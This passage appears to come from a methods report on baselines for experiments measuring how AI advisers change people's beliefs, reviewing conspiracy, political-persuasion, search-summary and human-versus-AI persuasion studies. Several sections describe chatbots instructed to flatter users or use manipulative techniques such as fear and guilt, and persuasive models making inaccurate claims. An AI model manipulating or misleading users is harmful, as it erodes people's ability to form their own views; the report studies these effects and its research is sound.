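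When the control group chats with an AI, the choice of model matters as well as the topic. If the same model talks to both groups and flatters everyone, any general effect of the flattery cancels out when the groups are compared. This helps a researcher who wants to study the adviser's arguments, but it removes part of the effect that a researcher concerned about flattery wants to measure.

### The conspiracy experiments

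In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) show how much researchers can learn by using an unrelated chat as the baseline. They had reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI substantially reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Their new paper replicates that result and investigates its cause in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. A language model summarized this in one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who gave a rating of at least 50. They then had their assigned conversation and rated the statement again.

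The second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, randomly assigned its 903 participants to a dialogue that challenged their belief, a single AI-written message tailored to it, or a dialogue on an unrelated topic. To avoid depending on one arbitrary placebo, the researchers randomly gave each control participant one of three topics: cats versus dogs, firefighters, or the American medical system. This is a small version of the remedy Porter and Velez propose. But three topics are few, and a chat about the medical system might not be neutral for someone whose conspiracy theory concerns vaccines.

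| Arm | Participants | Average fall in belief | Moved from above 50 to below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about the belief | 336 | 14.6 points | 23.1% |
| Single tailored message | 364 | 11.8 points | 16.8% |
| Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 points | 1.5% |

After adjustment for first ratings, belief differed by 13.1 points between the two kinds of dialogue, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 16.5. First ratings averaged about 81 and the researchers had excluded everyone below 50, so ratings could have fallen through regression to the mean. In the control group, regression, drift and the experience of chatting combined lowered belief by only about 1.4 points.

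More people dropped out of the dialogue about their belief (5.1%) than out of the unrelated dialogue (2.4%). If the dropouts were people the AI had annoyed, the measured contrast would be too large. Costello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis as though no one who left had changed their mind, and the contrast was still 12.5 points.

Comparison with the unrelated chat does not show whether people changed their minds simply because they spent several minutes thinking about their belief. The first experiment, which had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, helps answer this, although it had no untreated group. It compared a standard dialogue, which lowered belief by 10.9 points, with seven variations. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though the AI still said the theory was false.

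People in that condition also spent time on their belief, in conversation with an AI that disagreed with them. So thinking time, drift, regression and the experience of chatting can't explain most of the effect, unless some of these factors raised belief while others lowered it. The 3.8 points by themselves are only a shift in belief. The control group's 1.4 points shouldn't be subtracted from them, because that figure comes from a different experiment with a different model.

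Another variation tested the effect of writing alone. Some participants rated their belief before writing down their evidence, and others rated it afterwards. Their average ratings were 82.5 and 80.5 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A short written explanation therefore did little to weaken these beliefs, though longer reflection might do more.

None of the other changes detectably weakened the effect. These were telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, telling the AI to inform instead of persuade, and roughly halving the length of its replies. But each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so smaller contributions could have gone unnoticed. The "no facts" instruction also removed several things at once, including citations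 and precise claims.

Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that the effect grew by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. It was still almost 11 points among people whose trust was well below average. Using an unrelated chat as the baseline can't remove the influence of trust, because a chatbot discussing cats makes no claims about the conspiracy that anyone could take on trust.

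### Why this baseline overstates steering

If facts and reasoning cause most of the change in belief, any good source of facts would produce a large contrast with no assistance. The single message, which involved no conversation, lowered belief by about 10 points more than the unrelated chat did. A well-chosen article or a knowledgeable friend might also lower belief more than an unrelated chat would. Anyone who calls the whole contrast steering must therefore also call the effect of the article or the friend steering.

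In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments from 2024 and 2025 with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. They instructed 19 AI models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and compared people's later opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

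Much of this effect does not require a conversation. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points relative to the control group, and talking to the same model added 2.9 points. The message alone therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, although it too was written to persuade. Conversations with more information moved people further. Across persuasive strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

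Information can also be false. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but about 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions. The comparison with no assistance counts a point gained from a false claim the same as a point gained from a true one, so it can't show that an adviser is harmless or that it is steering people.

No assistance is still the right baseline in some cases. One, discussed earlier, is deciding whether to offer an adviser to people who would otherwise have no help. Another is when an adviser volunteers an opinion on something the user never asked about. A person who asked for a recipe and received a view on farm subsidies would probably not have looked up farm subsidies otherwise, so a search or an expert would be an unrealistic alternative.

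A no-assistance baseline is also the right one for estimating an adviser's total effect. An election authority that wants to know how many votes a chatbot could change needs to measure the full shift in votes, whether it comes from sound information or from flattery. If the only aim is to rank several advisers, the choice of control group hardly matters, because the same control average is subtracted from each adviser's result.

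A contrast of zero with no assistance is easily misread as showing that the adviser has no influence. Suppose people would normally search the web and reach 50, but they use the adviser instead and end at 41, the same as they would with no assistance. The contrast is zero, yet by replacing the search, the adviser has kept them from learning what would have moved them by 9 points.

### When the control group already uses AI

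All of this assumes that people in the control group go without assistance. That is becoming harder to arrange, because many participants already use AI in everyday life and some may use it to complete the study. Costello and colleagues had a language model screen participants' written answers and flag any that seemed to be written by AI.

If a share c of the control group consults a similar adviser about the same question during the study, and the effect is the same for them as for anyone else, then:

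measured contrast = (1 − c) × true contrast

If the true difference between people with and without an adviser is 15 points, but a third of the control group consults one at home, the measured difference will be 10. The problem is small when people answer again within minutes, and larger when the researcher waits two weeks to see whether the effect lasts. Dividing 10 by two-thirds recovers the 15 only if the advice at home has the same effect as the adviser in the study, and if the people who seek it out respond like everyone else.

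Use of a chatbot before the study is harder to deal with. If participants discussed the question with one last month, their first rating of 40 already includes its influence. The experiment then measures the effect of one more conversation, which may be small because they have already heard the arguments. Over several years of such experiments, the measured effect could shrink while the adviser's total influence on the population grew.

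Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing claims too new or too obscure for participants to have asked an AI about, though the results may then not apply to familiar questions. Excluding everyone who uses AI regularly would leave an increasingly unusual sample. It is often better to keep these people, record what they use, and describe the baseline as ordinary life with ordinary access to AI. This is also the baseline that matters to the library deciding whether to install an adviser.

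### Effects on a whole population

An adviser can also influence people who never use it, because its users talk to their neighbours, write for newspapers and vote. Imagine a town in which using the adviser raises a person's rating by 15 points, and everyone's rating also rises by 1 point for every 10% of the town that uses it. Leaving drift aside:

rating = 40 + 15 (for users only) + 10 × share of the town using the adviser

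If half the town uses the adviser, users average 60 and non-users average 45. An experiment that randomly gives half the residents access will correctly find a difference of 15 points. Multiplying this by the half of the town that uses the adviser gives an estimated rise in average opinion of 7.5 points. The actual rise is 12.5 points, from 40 to 52.5. The comparison misses the other 5 points because they affected users and non-users equally.

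A related danger is that a shared adviser makes people's opinions converge. If it moves people who start at 20 up to 50, and an equal number who start at 80 down to 50, the average stays the same but the disagreement disappears. An experiment on individuals can detect this if the control group uses no AI and the researcher compares the spread of opinions in each arm as well as the average. If the control group already uses the same adviser at home, opinions in both arms will cluster around 50, and the experiment will show no difference in average or spread.

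A shared adviser also makes people's mistakes more alike. When a thousand people consult a thousand different sources, many of their errors cancel in the average. If they all consult one model that is wrong by 3 points, the average is wrong by 3 points too.

To capture effects that pass between people, researchers can use a cluster design, which randomises whole groups such as towns, schools or library branches. Comparing towns that have the adviser with towns that do not would recover the full 12.5 points, provided that people in the comparison towns have little contact with it. Researchers can also offer the adviser to randomly chosen people in each town and vary the share who receive the offer from town to town. In the invented model, residents without the adviser would average 47.5 in a town where 75% of people use it and 40 in a town where nobody does, and the 7.5-point difference is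 influence that reached them only through other people.

Cluster designs need many more participants, because people in the same town resemble each other. If each town contributes n people and a fraction ρ of the variation in ratings lies between towns, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 20 towns, 200 people in each, and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 10.95, so 4,000 participants provide about as much information as 365 independent ones.

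A staggered design makes group randomisation easier to accept, because every group eventually gets the adviser. A library system with 40 branches could introduce it in ten randomly chosen branches each quarter and compare branches that have it with those still waiting. National events affect both groups, so their effects cancel out. But the comparison ends when the last branches get the adviser, so measuring a convergence that takes ten years would require some branches to wait ten years. People who visit several branches would also blur the difference between the groups.

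Neither design provides a baseline without AI if residents of every town can already use the same adviser on their phones. A developer could still introduce a new version in randomly chosen regions first. That would measure the population-level effect of the update, but not any influence that the old and new versions share. To test the effect of sharing one adviser, the developer could give some towns a single version and others a mixture of versions with different leanings, then compare how much people within each town disagree. If sharing an adviser causes convergence, opinions should be closer together in the single-version towns, even if the average opinion is the same in both groups of towns.

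## Web search and fixed reading material

When the baseline is no assistance, everything people learn from an adviser counts as its influence, including facts they could have quickly found with a search engine. A web search baseline excludes the effect of learning those facts, so the comparison measures the effect of getting information from the adviser instead of from a source people already use.

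For many political questions, people would search the web if they didn't ask an AI. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. Over the previous four weeks, 29% had used internet search and 9% had used AI chatbots to find out about politics.

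An AI adviser selects the facts, arranges them and answers objections, whereas search users choose their own queries and links, and can look for pages that agree with them. Researchers can get more control by giving everyone in the comparison group the same reading material. That makes the baseline easy to reproduce, but the result depends on who wrote the text and which side it favours.

### The UK AI Security Institute's trials

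Most of the researchers who wrote the survey work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They also ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in total. The main trial assigned 1,147 people to research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model, all much weaker than today's systems.

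Participants rated statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale of agreement. Each person then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. The other two topics show how much the same person's ratings changed without any research.

The trial therefore has two baselines. Comparing researched topics with unresearched ones measures the effect of research relative to no assistance, and comparing chatbot users with search users measures the effect of the chatbot relative to search.

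Luettgau and colleagues measured political opinion by asking participants to rate progressive statements, such as that asylum seekers should find it easier to stay in the UK, and conservative statements that said the opposite. They estimated how much agreement with the progressive statements rose relative to the conservative ones on topics participants had researched, beyond any such change on topics they had not. They measured knowledge the same way, using true and false statements.

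| Outcome | Effect of research, relative to untouched topics | Extra effect of using a chatbot, relative to search |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with true over false statements | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Agreement with progressive over conservative statements | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |

The brackets show 95% intervals. The figures are in log-odds, so an effect of 0.23 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by e^0.23, or about 1.26. True statements scored 0.67 log-odds higher than false ones overall, or about one point on the seven-point scale, so an effect of 0.23 is roughly a third of a point.

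The 0.23 is an average over both groups. Together with the difference of 0.02, it implies an effect of about 0.24 for chatbot users and 0.22 for search users, which fits the identity from the invented case:

chatbot − none = (chatbot − search) + (search − none)

0.24 = 0.02 + 0.22

Readers of these results could report either that chatbots move people toward progressive views or that chatbots make almost no difference to people's views, depending on which baseline they use.

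The trial found almost no difference between chatbots and search, but it did not rule out one large enough to matter. The researchers had decided in advance to treat effects between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, which amounts to setting an equivalence margin. They argue that the interval for the knowledge difference further supports there being no difference because it contains this whole range. But to show equivalence, the interval has to fit inside the negligible range. This one runs from −0.09 to 0.13, and its upper end is half as large as the entire effect of research. Because intervals narrow with the square root of the number of participants, fitting this one inside the range would take about five times as many people, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

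A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared GPT-4o under its default instructions with versions told to flatter users' existing beliefs or to persuade them of a position. The instructions made no detectable difference to knowledge (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). This result is compatible with the large persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The persuasive chatbot in the UK trial could use only accurate information, and the researchers chose at random which side it would argue for. If it pushed half of its users each way, the effects would largely cancel in an average that ignores direction.

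Luettgau and colleagues list several limits on their conclusions. They studied four issues in one country during one election cycle, kept sessions short, and left out models known for a strong political slant. The web search in their study had no AI features, and their chatbots could not search the web, although most chatbots now can.

A smaller experiment with a newer model had a similar result. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated topic, such as school uniforms, with either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a custom search engine. About two-thirds of each group kept the same attitude (66.3% with the chatbot and 67.7% with search). Five chatbot users and three search users switched sides. The two groups also listed similar numbers of new arguments afterwards, 2.77 and 2.58 on average. But the researchers planned the sample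 to detect a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. They also cite experiments with 10,462 participants in which people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

Chatbot users finished sooner than search users in the UK trial (17.9 minutes against 19.8) but took longer in Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's experiment (479 seconds against 329). *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two other experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people needed. Extra time on the topic could therefore add to an adviser's influence in one study and reduce it in another.

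### Why matching search does not make a shift correct

In the UK trial, chatbots and search moved people about equally far toward progressive statements, but this does not show that people should have moved that way. In the invented case, suppose the adviser and the search engine would both have brought people to 50, while careful reflection would have brought them to 42. The contrast with search would be zero, even though both groups would be 8 points too high.

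Any slant that chatbots and web search share cancels out when one effect is subtracted from the other. Chatbots learn from much of the same writing that search engines index, so a slant in that writing could reach people through both. The evidence on these topics may also favour the progressive side, or participants may have leaned toward answers they thought the researchers wanted. Each of these explanations is compatible with a difference of 0.02.

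Research also helped people tell true statements from false ones, which makes it more plausible that they changed their opinions because they learned accurate facts. But they could have learned those facts and changed their opinions for another reason. Several of the opinion statements also concern values, such as whether prisons should punish offenders or rehabilitate them, which facts alone can't settle.

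The measure of knowledge depends on the researchers' answer key too. They took the true statements from reputable think tanks' reports, but one of these statements is that renewables already provide half of the UK's energy, which is roughly right for electricity and wrong for energy as a whole. The key also marks as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, though some have claimed this. With either tool, a participant who looked these points up carefully could lose marks for doing so.

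The same reasoning applies when an adviser and a search engine disagree. If an adviser brings people to 56 and a search brings them to 50, the adviser may have misled them by 6 points, or it may have found something that the search missed.

### One-sided cards as the baseline

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used fixed reading material instead of a search engine. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Each participant recorded an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers chose which direction to push it.

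About a third of participants read six flip cards that favoured the chosen side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for that side. In the "explicit steering" version, the model was told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the "non-explicit steering" version, it had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

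One of the study's outcomes, "strengthened belief", is measured among people whose initial view was neutral or already on the chosen side. It counts those who then moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who had put 60% of the money into the risky fund would have to raise this to at least 80%. The comparison between arms is still randomised because the researchers selected people for this analysis using only their initial view and the chosen direction, both of which were settled before anyone read a card or used the chatbot.

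The counts in the study's appendix show how it arrived at its odds ratios:

| Domain | Arm | Strengthened | Not strengthened | Share strengthened | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Explicit steering | 316 | 328 | 49% | 0.96 |
| Finance | Cards | 99 | 489 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Health | Explicit steering | 333 | 234 | 59% | 1.42 |
| Health | Cards | 315 | 231 | 58% | 1.36 |

The odds ratio divides the odds in the chatbot arm by the odds in the card arm:

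finance: (316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

health: (333 / 234) / (315 / 231) = 1.04

The chatbot strengthened belief in 49% of its users, compared with 17% of card readers, or about 2.9 times as often. The odds ratio is higher, at 4.76, because it compares odds rather than shares. Its 95% interval is 3.65 to 6.21, based on a standard error for the log odds ratio of √(1/316 + 1/328 + 1/99 + 1/489), or about 0.136. The 99 card readers whose belief strengthened are the smallest group and limit the precision most, contributing more than half of the sum under the root.

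The chatbot strengthened belief in a larger share of people in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The ratio is lower in health because the cards were so effective there. Taken alone, the two ratios misleadingly suggest that the chatbot was highly persuasive about money and hardly persuasive about health.

The authors found that the health cards were significantly more effective than the cards in the other two domains, and they suggest that this may partly explain the model's weak performance. The finance cards summarised analysts' opinions and the policy cards supposedly drew on top Google results, while the health cards were invented reviews from a focus group. Readers may well find a review such as "I was out cold in 15 minutes!" more convincing than an analyst's view of diversification.

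If the health cards had been as weak as the finance cards, the same chatbot results would have given an odds ratio of about 7 (1.42 divided by 0.20). This figure only illustrates how much the ratio depends on the denominator, since people may change their minds more easily about supplements than about funds, whoever is persuading them. The model itself also seems to have been less impressive on health. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable there, and the authors suspect that its built-in safeguards on health topics made it less engaging.

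On the health topic, 300 of the 600 people whose chatbot had the non-explicit instructions moved at least halfway to the end of the scale in the chosen direction. A larger share of those given the cards did so, which is why the odds ratio for strengthened belief was 0.73, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.93. On its own, that ratio could be misread as showing that the chatbot had put people off the supplement it was promoting.

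All three arms pushed people in a chosen direction. The study had no arm with balanced information and no arm without information. The odds ratios therefore measure how much more effective the chatbot was than six short pieces of one-sided text. This is the right baseline for a developer who wants to know whether propaganda from a chatbot is more dangerous than a leaflet. A search arm would be better for estimating how far the chatbot would move people who would otherwise have looked the matter up.

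The study also can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of what the chatbot said, because the cards and the chatbot used different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to separating the two by having the same model write the fixed message and hold the conversation.

In the policy domain, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the study found no significant difference between the two sets of instructions in any policy outcome. If the study had compared each version only with the cards, both would have looked more effective than the baseline, and readers could not have seen how little the extra manipulation added.

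### Search pages now contain AI answers

A researcher who sends participants to Google today may be giving many of them an AI adviser. Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results for some searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the US in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health.

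How often AI summaries appeared varied widely with the wording of the search. They appeared for 64.7% of searches worded as questions and 9.5% of the others, and for 3.4% of two-word searches and 58.1% of those with six words or more. Sport made up half of the sample, so the overall rate may not describe the searches people make when forming an opinion. But if study participants are given a question to investigate and type it in word for word, most of them may see an AI summary.

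Many people who see an AI summary in their search results read no further. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that, in data from 2025, users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Summaries may appear for different kinds of questions, so this comparison doesn't establish that they reduce clicks. However, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a randomised field experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

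The summaries can also change people's opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with pages that had no summary, the summaries shifted attitudes toward the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms had a larger effect at the top of the page than in the middle. These summaries were deliberately one-sided, so real ones may have less effect.

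A search baseline with AI summaries can therefore give a different answer from one without them. Suppose that in the invented case people would average 50 after an ordinary search and 53 after a search with summaries. The adviser still brings them to 56, but its contrast with search falls from 6 points to 3:

adviser − plain search = (adviser − search with summaries) + (search with summaries − plain search)

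6 = 3 + 3

The library needs the 3-point figure because its visitors already see these summaries. A researcher studying the influence of AI in general needs the 6-point figure.

Search without AI also influences what people read, because the engine determines which pages come first. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that five websites supplied 47% of all first-page links. The equivalent five-site share for sources cited in AI summaries was 20%. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the summaries' sources averaged 0.73 and the first-page results 0.61, though the researchers could score only about half of the first-page results. But the cited pages did not support 11% of the 98,020 claims that the researchers identified in the summaries. Most of these unsupported claims were missing from the cited pages, but for 4.1% of all claims, the pages contained contradictory or conflicting evidence. *The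 Rise of AI Search* reports that links and citations increase people's trust in AI search results even when the citations are wrong.

### Diversity and falsehoods

Two people who search for the same topic may read different pages, while two people who ask the same chatbot may hear much the same answer. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested whether AI answers contain a narrower range of claims than the web. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 AI systems and split the answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the diversity of each system's output:

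diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The measure can be read as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four equally common claims have a diversity of 4. If one of them makes up 85% of the total and the other three 5% each, the diversity is about 1.8.

Averaged over the topics, the top 40 Google results scored 3,110 and the best AI system, GPT-5, scored 2,621, so the search results were 18.7% more diverse. The researchers treat this gap as a minimum. It is probably larger, because their 40 web pages covered a smaller share of what search could return than their AI samples covered of what each system could produce. Newer systems were mostly more diverse than older ones, and giving a system web pages to draw on increased its diversity. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in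 *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, still found that frontier models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a small standard one.

But hardly anyone reads 40 search results or asks a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways. These figures describe what a whole population might encounter, and someone who reads only the first link may see a narrower range of claims than someone who has a long conversation with a chatbot. In an experiment, a difference in the diversity of claims would show up mainly in the spread of opinions within each arm. The UK trial found similar average changes, but this does not show whether chatbot users' opinions ended up closer together than search users' opinions did.

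Diversity also doesn't guarantee truth, since false claims add to it. In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries on search pages did so more often still. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them.

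The test was easy for ordinary search to pass, because NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. One good link was enough, even if few people would have clicked on it. But half of the questions assumed the false story was true, and Google objected that such searches are rare. The test also measured only what the tools displayed, so it doesn't show what anyone came to believe.

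The company Forum AI got a less flattering result for chatbots when it put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four of them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This is compatible with NPR's finding, because an answer can debunk a false story and still get a date wrong. The error rate also does not show whether people would have been better informed by searching. Finding that out would require checking the pages they would have read instead.

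### Specifying and logging a search arm

"Participants used web search" is too vague a description for anyone to repeat the study or interpret its result. A full description should cover:

- The search engine, the country and dates of the study, and whether participants used their own accounts, since location and browsing history can affect the results.
- Whether AI summaries appeared as usual or the researchers hid them, and whether participants could use the engine's own chatbot.
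- The exact wording of the task, because people who copy a question into the search box are more likely to get an AI answer.
- Any minimum or maximum amount of use. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, for example, required at least one query but set no upper limit.
- What happens when someone in the search arm opens a separate chatbot.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also logged every query, click and chat message, and how long people spent. Laboratory studies can use a browser extension for this, such as the one in *SearchLog* (2026). But a log of queries and clicks misses people who read the AI summary without clicking on anything, so the researcher also needs a copy of each results page as the participant saw it, including the text of any summary, and a record of whether the participant expanded the summary.

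A saved copy of a search results page should contain what Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's software collected. The software looked for the "AI Overview" label, opened the full summary, and saved the text, the cited links and the other first-page results. It used a fresh browser with no history, which suits a study of Google, but to record what particular people saw, the software has to run in the participants' own browsers.

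Repeating the searches later is a poor way to find out what people saw in July. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches that had failed its test, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said that some of its own responses had already changed.

To measure the effect of AI summaries, a researcher should decide at random which participants see them. If the researcher instead uses the logs to compare participants who saw a summary with those who did not, a difference in outcomes might not be due to the summaries, because the two groups worded their searches differently and may have differed in knowledge or interest before they began.

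*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an experiment that the Washington Post ran on its website in October and November 2024. The newspaper assigned 37,561 readers to see either ordinary search results or the same kind of results with an AI answer above them. Both groups searched the same articles with the same underlying search system, so the comparison separates the effect of the AI answer from the choice of sources. The share of readers assigned to each group changed from day to day, and the groups differed slightly but detectably before their first search. Adjusting for those differences and for the week of the first search barely changed the estimates. This adjustment was possible only because the newspaper had recorded when each reader entered the experiment and what they had done beforehand.

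## A human adviser or expert

People often take a hard question to another person, such as a doctor, a teacher, a priest, or a friend who is good with money. In the invented case, the AI adviser's contrast was only 1 point when the baseline was a human expert, and 15 points when it was no assistance.

Many people would be reassured if an AI changed minds no more than teachers, doctors and counsellors do. Society already accepts that these professionals change minds, and often pays them to do it, so the AI's influence may seem acceptable too.

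### The argument from accepted human influence

The argument has two premises: that human experts' influence is acceptable, and that the AI moves people no further than those experts do. An experiment can support only the second premise, usually by measuring the average effect per conversation. The conclusion that the AI's influence is acceptable does not follow if human experts' influence is acceptable partly because of things this average does not measure.

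An AI can hold far more conversations than a human adviser. A counsellor who sees 1,000 people a year and an AI that talks to 10 million may both move people by 14 points, but only the AI could change the result of a national vote. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that effort and opportunity limit how much persuading a human can do, whereas an AI can work continuously and reach very large audiences at once.

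Human advisers also differ from one another, so their errors partly cancel across a population, whereas a shared AI's errors do not. Averaging over several questions can hide this difference. Suppose the AI pushes answers up by 5 points on half of a trial's 100 questions and down by 5 points on the rest, while the counsellors' influences cancel on each question. The average difference between the AI and the counsellors is zero, yet on every question the AI leaves the whole population 5 points from where the counsellors would have. A researcher can detect this only by reporting the results for each question separately.

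Human experts are also accountable for their advice. A doctor who gives reckless advice can lose her licence, and her patients can sue her or get a second opinion. Matching a doctor's average influence does not make an AI liable in the same way. Safeguards like the doctor's matter because listeners are poor judges of accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which tested human and AI persuaders on political questions, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the AI.

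An AI that influences people more than a doctor does is not necessarily a worse adviser, since it may just have had more time to explain the evidence. A human baseline shows what would change if an AI took over conversations that people now have with humans, and the result depends heavily on which humans are used for comparison.

### Expert persuaders against an AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In most of the conversations, an AI or a human tried to persuade the participant. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an unrelated chat with an AI, and did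 not tell them whether their partner was human.

The researchers sought out strong human persuaders and gave them incentives to try hard. All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters voted on which policies the experiment would cover. For each conversation, the debaters and the tournament winners also earned a bonus that increased with their effectiveness relative to the AI.

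| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect, relative to an unrelated chat | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
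| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people about 13 points further than the unrelated chat did. With the elite debaters as the human baseline, this splits as follows:

AI − unrelated chat = (AI − debaters) + (debaters − unrelated chat)

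12.9 = 4.6 + 8.3

Nearly two-thirds of the AI's effect, measured against an unrelated chat, would also have occurred with a debater. With a random layperson, the share is little more than a third. "More persuasive than a human" can therefore mean a lead of 4 points over a debater or 8 over a layperson.

The last two rows understate how much the gap narrowed after coaching. The 4.1 compares the coached debaters with the AI in the second experiment alone, and the corresponding figure for the first experiment is 6.0, not 4.6. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims, but their own effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

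Choosing a better individual would not have reversed the result. In the first two experiments, the highest of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual humans was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

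The gap between human and AI influence also depends on when the researcher measures it. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI still had a detectable lead of 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). If differences of less than 3 points in either direction count as equivalence, the AI was clearly more influential than the humans straight after the conversation but equivalent to them ten months later.

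These persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. The researchers warn that the AI may not be more persuasive than humans whom the audience already knows and trusts. Many of the teachers and doctors whose influence society accepts are known and trusted in this way.

### Whether to equalise speed and length

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added an AI that had to write at a human pace.

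Delaying the messages was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the planned sample collected so far, and M is the model's average message length so far. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model averages 45 words over the rest of the sample, its overall average will be 51.

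At this pace, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), compared with 4.1 points at its normal pace.

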